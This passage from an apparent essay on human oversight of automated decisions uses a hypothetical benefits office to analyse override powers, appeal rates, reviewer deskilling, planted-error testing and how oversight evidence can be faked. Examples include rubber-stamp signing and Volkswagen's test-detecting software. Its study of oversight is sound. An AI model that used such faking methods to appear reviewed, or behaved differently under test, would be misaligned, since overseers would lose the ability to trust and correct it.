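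Questioning can help too, if it is detailed enough. *A first person access* repeated the choice-swapping experiment, but had an expert help some participants describe how they had made their choice. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with about 20% under the ordinary procedure. A supervisor at the benefits office could pick five refusals at random each afternoon, close the files and ask the officer what the large deposits were and why they counted as savings. At three minutes a file, this would take 15 minutes, and the officer would still have a reasonable chance of remembering the answers.

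## Requiring that the human can reverse the decision

An officer who knows that a refusal is wrong may still be unable to change it. A drafter could deal with this through an outcome requirement that "officers must be able to reverse any refusal". But "reverse" can mean three things:

- refusing a recommendation before it takes effect, for example by paying a claim that the system recommended refusing;
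- stopping a process while it runs, for example by halting all outgoing refusals after the system starts rejecting everyone with a hyphenated surname;
- undoing a decision afterwards, for example by reopening a claim and sending the claimant the missing money.

In *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to overseeing AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) say agencies should have the power to suspend a system or end its use, and staff should have the time and support to overturn its decisions. An agency could easily provide one without the other. For example, its director may be able to switch the system off while its officers can't reverse a denied claim.

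### What each power needs

Each power needs legal permission, a technical means, enough time, someone who notices the error, and no penalty for acting. The table shows what these might involve in the benefits office.

| | Refusing a recommendation | Stopping the system | Undoing a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal permission** | The officer may pay a claim without a supervisor's consent | Someone on duty may suspend refusals | The law lets the office reopen a closed claim |
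| **Technical means** | A "pay" option on the case screen | A switch that holds back letters and keeps the files intact | Software that can reopen a file and send back payments |
| **Time** | Enough minutes per file before the letter goes out | A halt before many more letters go out | An appeal before the deadline, and before the harm becomes permanent |
| **Someone who notices** | The officer, from one file | Someone who compares many files | Usually the claimant |
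| **No penalty** | Overrides don't count against the officer's quota | Nobody blames the person who halted the system for the backlog | Appealing doesn't put the claimant's other payments at risk |

An office that lacks any item in a column lacks that power, at least for some cases.

After the letter goes out, the claimant becomes the main check on the decision. This helps when the claimant knows something the officer overlooked, such as the source of a $5,000 deposit. But it also makes correction one-sided, because people who receive money by mistake seldom appeal.

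Stopping the system helps only if the pause is less harmful than the decision. If the office stops the system from refusing new claims, the 12 claimants who should have been paid that day still have no money. Their officer needs the power to pay them, not just to withhold a signature. If the system were cutting off existing payments, stopping it would let those payments continue.

### How much appeals put right

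A drafter might accept some wrong decisions on the ground that people can appeal. How far that works depends on three factors:

> Share of wrong decisions put right = P(noticed and contested) × P(overturned if contested) × share of harm that can be undone

Health insurance illustrates the first two. Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. They often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

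Appeals changed about 9.3% of denials (0.115 × 0.807), or roughly 380,000. Applying this rate to *wrong* denials assumes that people appeal them as often as other denials and win as often. If a late approval undid 80% of the harm (an invented figure), appeals would undo about 7.4% of the harm from wrong denials. At the same rates of appeal and success, about one of the benefits office's 12 wrongly refused claimants would win an appeal, and the other 11 would get nothing.

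The low appeal rate is the main reason so few denials are overturned. Even if insurers granted every appeal, only 11.5% of denials would be overturned. If patients appealed half of all denials and won at the current rate, about 40% of denials would be overturned. They would probably win less often, because the extra appeals would include weaker cases. But their overall success rate would have to fall below 19% for fewer denials to be overturned than now.

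### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

These figures don't show that about 80% of all denials are wrong, because the appealed cases are not a random sample. Patients may be more likely to appeal if they have strong cases or doctors who are willing to do the paperwork, which would make the denials nobody appealed less likely to be wrong. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

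Suppose that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The error rate then depends on the 88.5% of denials that nobody appealed:

| Wrong among unappealed denials | Wrong among all denials | Wrong denials that appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 9.3% | 100% |
| **20%** | 27.0% | 34% |
| **80.7%** | 80.7% | 11.5% |

The published figures are consistent with all three rows. In the first, appeals catch every wrong denial, and in the last they miss nearly nine in ten. An insurer or regulator could find out which row is closest to the truth by having independent doctors review a random sample of the unappealed denials.

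Overturned denials may not even have been wrong. KFF notes that a denial could have been reasonable at the time if the first request lacked documents that the insurer needed. Success rates also vary widely, from 51.0% of appeals at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, only 28.7% of appeals succeeded in 2022. Differences in who appeals, and over which treatments, could explain much of this variation.

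Winning an appeal doesn't always repair the harm either. KFF warns that the delay may damage a patient's health. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban list ruined credit, worsened health and preventable death among the harms that algorithmic systems have caused in public benefits, and back payments don't reverse any of these.

### Is an unused power control?

Suppose an officer hasn't overridden a recommendation for a month, and the manager points out that the override button works. Whether the officer controlled those decisions depends partly on whether control requires using the power to override or only having it. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about blame.

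*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argues that someone can be morally responsible for an action even if they couldn't have done otherwise, which many people find obviously false. In its example, Black wants Jones to do something and is prepared to make him do it, but would rather not get involved. Black waits, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide not to do it. Jones then decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed.

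One objection, which *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* calls the flicker of freedom, is that Jones did have a small alternative. Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide differently, such as a moment's hesitation, and Jones could have given that sign. Frankfurt's defenders reply that a moment's hesitation is too slight to be what makes Jones responsible.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used such cases to separate *regulative control*, the ability to do otherwise, from *guidance control*. People have guidance control when they act from a mechanism, roughly a way of deciding, that is their own and responds to reasons. To count as responsive, the mechanism must let them recognise reasons in a regular pattern, and at least some good reason for acting differently would lead them to do so. Jones has only guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza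 think is enough for responsibility.

Suppose the benefits office's software secretly cancels every override. An officer reads ten files carefully, rightly agrees with the system's refusal of all ten claims, and so never tries to override one. Like Jones, the officer has guidance control over the ten refusals but no power to pay anyone.

By contrast, an officer who signs everything unread, using software that accepts overrides, could pay any claimant but would sign the same refusal whether the bank balance was $12,400 or zero. The officer responds to some reasons, and would stop signing if a colleague warned about hyphenated surnames, but doesn't respond to anything in the files. Fischer and Ravizza could still hold the officer responsible for adopting this way of working.

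Guidance control isn't enough to protect claimants, because the system may be wrong about the eleventh file. The careful officer would then press the button, and the software would cancel the override. In Frankfurt's story, Black and Jones happen to agree on a single decision, but a rule about human control matters most when the officer and the system disagree. A drafter who only wants someone to hold responsible might settle for guidance control, but protecting claimants requires both kinds of control.

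An unused power can therefore be real control, if the officer is paying attention and the button works. Baum and Laux make a similar point about people who watch a system and deliberately don't intervene. They don't change the output, but they would have prevented a defective one. Such people are hard to tell apart from those who aren't watching. In the benefits office, an attentive officer should have overridden some of the month's 240 or so wrong recommendations. If the system made only one mistake a year, a month without overrides would be almost no evidence of whether the officer was watching.

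Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* extends the idea of guidance control to omissions, and never overriding is also an omission. In one example from this debate, a man sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. It seems fair to blame him for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Similarly, an officer who ignores the files while the software cancels every override is to blame for not looking. Whoever disabled the button is to blame for the claimants' lost money, and a contract that holds the officer responsible for that loss blames the wrong person.

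### Losing the skill to notice errors

A reviewer can lose the ability to reverse wrong decisions even with the same override button, authority and time. Noticing an error takes skill, and people may lose skills they stop practising.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The software was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after they started using it.

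In the three months before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 colonoscopies they performed with the software off, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, though the difference from the original 28.4% could be chance.

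The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, or the doctors may have been more rushed, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

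Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, which isn't a significant difference. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software. Once they stopped, their results did not differ significantly from those at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did few colonoscopies in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

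Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using the software on other days. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is some evidence against this explanation. At a Japanese centre where half the examination units had such software, detection without it did not decline over three years of use. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss. The evidence that experienced doctors lose this skill permanently is weak, though it may decline while they use the software regularly.

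A benefits officer might go much longer without practice. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. New officers might never learn the work. Lenharo also describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those prompted to use an AI assistant later scored 50% on a quiz about the task, against 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

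Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, they don't need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. This argument is weaker for reviewers, because a surgeon can replace an old technique with a new one that works, but an officer who can't decide a claim unaided can no longer tell whether the system got it right.

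Nobody has shown that regular practice, the obvious remedy, works. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution. The Polish doctors performed 47% of their later colonoscopies without the software, so if their loss was real, doing nearly half the work unaided didn't prevent it. Having a benefits officer decide a dozen files a day before seeing the recommendations might not preserve the skill either, but it would at least let a supervisor see whether the officer was getting worse.

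### Decisions that nobody can undo

If nothing can undo the harm, the last factor in the correction formula is zero, so the product is zero even if every victim appeals and wins. For example, approving chemotherapy on appeal does not help a patient who has died waiting for it. A human can protect people from such decisions only by refusing the recommendation or stopping the process in time.

According to Baum and Laux, it matters whether someone can intervene before an output takes effect, not how long ago the system produced it. An office that holds its decisions for a weekly review can still prevent harm, while one that reviews them an hour after they take effect can only respond to it. Some processes, such as a self-driving car's emergency braking, happen too fast for anyone to overrule, so people have to exercise control beforehand, for example by adjusting how readily the car brakes.

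Many decisions gradually become permanent. A claimant whose payments are restored after two weeks may have borrowed from a friend, but one who waits six months may have lost their home. A deadline for deciding appeals, not just for submitting them, would help limit this.

Delaying a decision's effect also gives reviewers time, but it costs money. Suppose a system recommends ending home care for 240 people, 12 of whom still qualify. Care costs $300 a week per person, and the agency continues it for two weeks while officers check each case. The delay costs $600 for each of the 228 people who no longer qualify, or $136,800 in total. If the officers catch nine of the 12 errors, the agency has spent $15,200 for each person it protects, not counting the officers' pay. That may be worth spending if losing care could lead to a fall and a broken hip, but probably not if it means a missed cleaning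 visit.

The rule also has to specify what happens if no officer checks a file within the two weeks. If care then ends automatically, a backlog is enough to remove the protection. Continuing care until an officer has checked the file avoids this and gives the agency a financial reason to employ enough officers.

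## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An office has several ways to check whether its officers catch errors. The table applies each to three officers from earlier sections: one who signs everything unread, one who reads each file for 90 seconds and always agrees, and the conscientious officer, who overrides 9 of the day's 12 wrong recommendations and 12 of the 228 correct ones.

| Measure | Data needed | Signs unread | Reads, always agrees | Conscientious |
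|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Step completed** | Signed files | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Time per file** | Log of openings and signatures | 2 seconds | 90 seconds | 90 seconds |
| **Override rate** | Recommendations and final decisions | 0% | 0% | 8.75% |
| **Agreement when the system is right** | Right answers for a sample of files | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| **Agreement when the system is wrong** | Right answers for a sample of files | 100% | 100% | 25% |
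| **Hit rate on planted errors** | Files containing errors the tester put there | 0% | 0% | 75% |

The last row assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones, which is often doubtful.

Time per file can identify an officer who isn't reading, but not one who reads badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers code from an AI agent, some of which had a hidden defect. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect, so the gap overstates the difference in reviewing time. The programmers' own confidence would have been a worse measure, since they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the misses.

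To measure how often reviewers agree with a system when it is wrong, someone has to work out the right answers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, did this for a Los Angeles court where staff review requests for judgment against people who haven't responded to a debt claim. No AI was involved in the court's reviews. Staff spend about four minutes on a case, and the files average 55 pages. The researchers had three trained law students check each case independently, spending about 14 minutes each, and took the majority view. In a sample of 92 requests, they found six with defects that should have ruled out judgment, none of which the court had rejected.

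The court caught none of the six defects, though a court that caught a third of such defects would still miss all six about 9% of the time. Finding the right answers took roughly ten times as long as the court's own review.

### One override rate, many reviewers

Managers often look at the override rate because they already have the data. The override rate depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong (*p*), the hit rate (*h*) and the false override rate (*f*).

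> Override rate = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

In the benefits office *p* is 5%. A perfect reviewer (*h* = 1, *f* = 0) therefore overrides 5% of recommendations, or 12 files a day, and pays the 12 claimants who are owed money. A reviewer who catches no errors (*h* = 0) but wrongly overrides 5.3% of the correct recommendations has the same override rate, because 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.05. This reviewer pays 12 people a day who aren't owed money and leaves the 12 who are with nothing. An officer who picked 12 files a day at random would also have a 5% override rate and would catch about three wrongful refusals a week.

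The override rate does limit the hit rate, which can't be higher than the override rate divided by *p*. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who overrides 1% of them catches at most a fifth of the errors. An office that knows how often the system is wrong can therefore use a low override rate to prove that a reviewer is failing, but no override rate is enough to prove that one is succeeding. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes judges who followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the other 30% of their decisions were improvements.

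### Ability and readiness to override

An officer may have a high hit rate because they are good at spotting errors or because they override the AI often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as reading X-rays, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI.

Suppose the officer feels some doubt about every file. Wrong recommendations to refuse tend to cause more doubt than correct ones, but the amounts overlap, since some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The officer overrides a recommendation when the doubt passes a threshold. Ability is how well the officer's doubt separates wrong recommendations from correct ones, and readiness is how low the officer sets the threshold. Lowering it catches more errors but also overturns more correct refusals.

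The usual measure of ability is *d′*:

> *d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The conscientious officer has *h* = 75% and *f* = 5.3%, which gives a *d′* of 0.67 + 1.62 = 2.29. An officer who can't tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones has a *d′* of 0. The officers below all have a *d′* of 2.29 and differ only in readiness.

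| Officer | Wrong refusals caught, of 12 | Correct refusals overridden, of 228 | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reluctant** | 6 | 2 or 3 | 3.5% |
| **Conscientious** | 9 | 12 | 8.75% |
| **Ready** | 11 | About 35 | 19% |

Training might improve ability. Telling officers to "be more critical" may only change their readiness.

A single score for ability can mislead, however. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, analysed an experiment in which 31 airport screeners were more willing to flag bags after the researchers told them to be. Their *d′* fell, as if they had become less able. One possible explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which the formula ignores. The researchers recommend also calculating a version that gives the false alarm rate half the weight:

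> *d*ₐ = 1.26 × [*z*(*h*) − 0.5 × *z*(*f*)]

On this measure the three officers score about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3, so they no longer look equally able. Some wrongful refusals are also harder to catch than others. A claimant at the counter who is recorded as dead is easier to notice than a compensation letter on page 7. An office should therefore report the hit rate and the false override rate along with any score it calculates from them.

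Reviewers' readiness to flag errors also depends on how common errors are. Sterchi and colleagues describe experiments in which people flagged a smaller share of both dangerous and harmless bags when dangerous ones were rare. Officers will therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in a test where half the recommendations are wrong than they would if only 5% were wrong.

### How many planted errors a test needs

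Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that "a review step that nobody has tested is a signature" and recommends planting known errors to see how often reviewers catch them. The quoted claim goes a little far, since an untested reviewer may be very good, but the office has no way of showing it.

A test needs more planted errors than a drafter might expect. To estimate a hit rate *h* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, the approximate number is:

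> *n* = 1.96² × *h*(1 − *h*) / *E*²

For a hit rate of about 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01 = 61.5, or 62 planted errors. Narrowing the margin to 5 points requires about 246 planted errors. To estimate a false override rate of about 5% to within 5 points, the office also needs roughly 73 files it knows are correct.

A single test with ten planted errors is a poor basis for disciplining an officer. If officers must catch at least nine of the ten, one who catches 75% of errors on average would pass about a quarter of the time, and one who catches 90% on average would fail about a quarter of the time.

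At three planted errors a day, testing one officer on 62 errors would take about a month. Pooling results from several officers would be faster, but it would measure the office as a whole and might not reveal an officer who catches nothing. The alternative is to use real errors. At an error rate of 5%, someone would have to re-review about 1,240 ordinary files to find 62 wrong recommendations, which would take more than 160 hours at eight minutes a file.

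The result may also go out of date. Langer and colleagues say that one difficulty of empirical testing is deciding when to retest, such as after a software update or a change of staff.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. Real bombs almost never turn up in cabin baggage, so a screener could work for decades without anyone learning whether they would spot one. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it. Screeners are told the result, so they get feedback they would otherwise rarely receive. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

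Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the item was at an odd angle, seemed to pass through something else, or was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the item was projected onto loose belongings in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected into a bag.

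Unrealistic images are generally easier to spot, so the researchers think screeners would probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats. The researchers still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the fake images also do better on a certification test.

In two studies, automated reviewers also caught planted errors more often than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI models checking hardware designs missed real bugs in 28 of 504 reviews but artificial bugs in only 9 of 504 reviews of the same designs. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested software that decides whether to hold back an AI model's answers to database questions. It held back at least 70% of every kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. The likely reason is that a planted error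 is often a single change to a correct answer, while a real one usually comes with other details that fit it. That reason applies to human reviewers too, although people may differ from software.

The benefits office could reduce this problem by reusing real mistakes, such as refusals overturned on appeal, with the names and dates changed. However, these would include only the kinds of error that claimants notice and contest.

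False alarms are also easier to count at an airport than in the office. Nearly every real bag is harmless, so the airport can treat almost every alarm on an ordinary bag as false. In the office, an override on an ordinary file may well be right, so someone has to check whether it was.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether reviewers notice a system getting worse. In the trial, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50%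 and finally 0%. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so every correct answer required an override and the hit rate was also 58%. Yet only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. Many had overridden bad advice several times without concluding that the system was failing.

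Someone counting overrides would have had a better chance of noticing. The published accuracy implies that participants can't have overridden more than about 29% of the advice in the first block, but they overrode 58% in the last. The override rate is a poor measure of reviewers' ability, but a sharp rise can help reveal a malfunction. If overrides in the benefits office jumped from 20 a day to 60, a manager would have reason to inspect the system even if no officer had complained. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions across many cases.

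Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice. This didn't improve accuracy overall, though the researchers had expected it to help. In the last block, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so some of them had been right and then changed their minds. Their confidence in those initial answers had fallen, however. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

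This weakens the argument that benefits officers would catch more errors if they recorded a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. Provisional decisions would still help with measurement, because comparing them with final decisions shows how often officers abandon a right answer.

The trial has limits. More than a third of the participants were students, each block had only ten recordings, and few real systems drop from 90% to 0% within hours. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, but doctors in practice can also examine the patient.

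### Other reviewers facing wrong advice

Hit rates in other recent studies are mostly below one half. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those overall rates, a benefits officer would stop about five of the 12 wrongful refusals and overturn about 23 correct ones.

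The *EduPanel* experts also often recognised a bad rating without acting on it. They changed their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after seeing a correct AI rating (17%). Officers may therefore score better on a test of whether they can tell that a recommendation looks wrong than on one that records what they do about it.

The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Their success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the same people could score very differently depending on which errors a tester plants. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier code performed. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the result offers some support for giving reviewers feedback, as airports do. Visible failures had a much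 shorter effect. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Reviewers do better when they can check the advice quickly. Worledge and colleagues also gave 66 law students a checklist and up to ten minutes per case to review debt cases. Half saw AI recommendations that cited passages in the file. These students were about 5 percentage points more accurate than the others on the average legal requirement, and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some that unaided students avoided. Even the unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases with disqualifying defects, compared with none of six at the court. The students knew they were in a study and had more time, so the comparison is better evidence about working conditions than about the court staff's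 ability.

Planners who lack such figures have to assume them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system flags. With ordinary review included, 24 jurisdictions reach the target error rate if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 27 do if reviewers correct all of them. The assumption may be reasonable there, because a flag shows reviewers where to look. It would be optimistic for the benefits office, where the system's advice directs reviewers away from the error.

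### What remains hard to measure

Rare catastrophic errors are the hardest to test for. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a rule of thumb that showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* consecutive checks without an error. For a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 files, that means 300,000 files, or about five years of the benefits office's work. Even then, the office would have tested the system but not whether its officers would catch the disaster. It can test the officers by planting simulated disasters, but only of kinds that someone has imagined. A good detection rate on ordinary errors isn't much reassurance either, since the physicians often overrode individual mistakes without noticing the general failure.

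Some cases have no agreed right answer. Suppose the rules excuse claimants who miss an interview for "good cause", and a claimant missed an interview to look after a sick neighbour. Two careful officers might disagree, so neither decision can count as a hit or a miss. Langer and colleagues give fairness as another example, because it has several definitions and a system can't satisfy them all at once. Even on the mostly factual questions in the Los Angeles files, the law students' agreement ranged from 88% to 100% across questions. An office could test officers only on files where a panel of experts agrees, but this would leave out the cases where human judgement may matter most.

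Systems that are better than their reviewers raise a different problem. Overrides improve accuracy only if they fix more decisions than they spoil, which means that:

> *h* / *f* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With 5% of recommendations wrong, the hit rate has to be more than 19 times the false override rate for review to increase the number of correct decisions. The conscientious officer's is about 14 times, so that officer gets fewer files right than one who signs everything unread. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the hit rate would have to be more than 99 times the false override rate. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

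The conscientious officer may still be worth having, because nine good overrides outweigh 12 bad ones if a wrongful refusal is more than a third worse than a wrongful payment. As a system improves, planted errors become less informative about the mistakes it still makes, because testers can plant only errors that people know how to construct, and the remaining real ones may be those that people find hardest to see.

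## Are outcome requirements harder to fake?

The main attraction of outcome requirements is that they seem harder to fake than procedural ones. Faking saves an organisation most of the expense of compliance if it can produce the same evidence without real control for much less money. If faking costs nearly as much as complying, the organisation may as well comply.

In the benefits office, reading all 240 files in full would take about 33 hours of officers' time a day, at 2,000 words a file. The table compares this with the least effort needed to fake each of five kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to fake.

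| Evidence | Cheapest way to fake it | Officers' time per day |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper power to override** | Add a sentence to the job description | None |
| **Signature** | Sign unread | 8 minutes |
| **Written reasons** | Sign reasons that a language model drafted | Little more than 8 minutes |
| **Logged review** | Keep each file open for eight minutes and do something else | Up to 33 hours |
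| **Planted-error score, set by an outsider** | Find out which files are planted | Very little with a leak, most of the 33 hours without one |

An office can fake the power to override by writing once that officers may change any decision. If no officer tries to, nobody finds out whether the office would have allowed it. A signature requirement takes more effort to fake because someone has to spend time signing every day. Written reasons are harder to fake than signatures, even though drafting them by machine adds little time, because a claimant can compare an invented reason with the file.

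A log of reading times is harder to fake than a signature because faking it uses up paid hours. The office pays the same wages whether or not its officers read the files, so it gains nothing if they don't. The log loses this advantage if the software lets an officer open 40 files at once. The planted-error score is about as easy to fake as a signature if the manager plants the errors.

The paper power and the planted-error score are both evidence of an outcome, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. Outcome requirements as a class are therefore not harder to fake. The claim is more plausible for rules that demand a test result, and there it rests on four premises:

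1. People can perform a step without its substance.
2. People can't perform well on a test without the ability it measures.
3. Performance under test carries over to ordinary work.
4. An inspector can afford the test.

### Steps that use up time

Robo-signing and Cigna's batch denials show that people can complete a required step without doing the work it is meant to involve. But some steps are much harder to fake than a signature. A builder can't meet a requirement for a 12-inch wall without building one that thick. The nearest equivalent for human review is a caseload limit. If each officer may decide at most 43 refusals a day, the office has to pay six officers, and their pay is nearly the whole cost of reading the files.

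Six officers can sign without reading as easily as one, as a defender of the premise could point out, because paying them for their time doesn't ensure that they review anything. But the office would then be paying for a real review without getting one, so its managers would have a reason to object. The premise is therefore strong for steps that take seconds, but weak for steps that use the same resources as a real review.

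### Good scores without good reviewers

Mock attacks test the guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, much as planted errors might test officers. Before a test in June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks. They won all four, and the site's manager became suspicious. The US Department of Energy's inspector general found, in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), that two of the participants had watched the simulations the day before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable.

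Current and former guards also alleged that, as far back as the mid-1980s, managers had revealed targets in advance and replaced guards scheduled to take part with better-prepared colleagues. Two employees named by witnesses denied passing on protected information, and the inspector general found no documents to settle the matter. A benefits office could easily do something similar by giving its best officer all the work on inspection day.

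Help can also come from a second AI system. KPMG Australia fined a partner A$10,000 for uploading a training manual to an AI tool to answer an exam question in a course about AI. Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training* reports that the partner was a registered company auditor and that the firm caught 28 employees misusing AI in internal assessments that financial year. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found 398 reviewers of scientific papers using AI after they had explicitly agreed not to, and rejected the 497 papers linked to them, according to its *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026).

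In each of these cases, the ability or information may not have come from the person taking the test. A good score is therefore evidence about the whole arrangement that produced it, including any leak, substitute or software. The premise holds if the tester controls who takes the test and what help they have. An office might argue that the test should allow the second AI system because its officers use it every day. Claimants may well benefit from that, but the score would then show that the two systems together catch errors. An officer who forwards one system's objections to the other has no more control than before.

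### Volkswagen's clean cars

A genuine test result can still be a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. The Justice Department's complaint covered about 584,000 vehicles, according to the Center for American Progress (2016). Software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

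Volkswagen is not a counterexample to the second premise, because its cars had the ability that the test was meant to measure. The company just didn't use that ability outside the laboratory. A benefits officer can do the same without software, by reading carefully only during the week when the testers usually come.

In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, whose engines passed the official emissions test but polluted more after a long stretch of highway driving. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers disputed that they had installed illegal devices, but settled.

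Tests can also mislead when nobody cheats. Early American airbags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, and then killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese uses this example in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* to show how much depends on what the regulator chooses to test.

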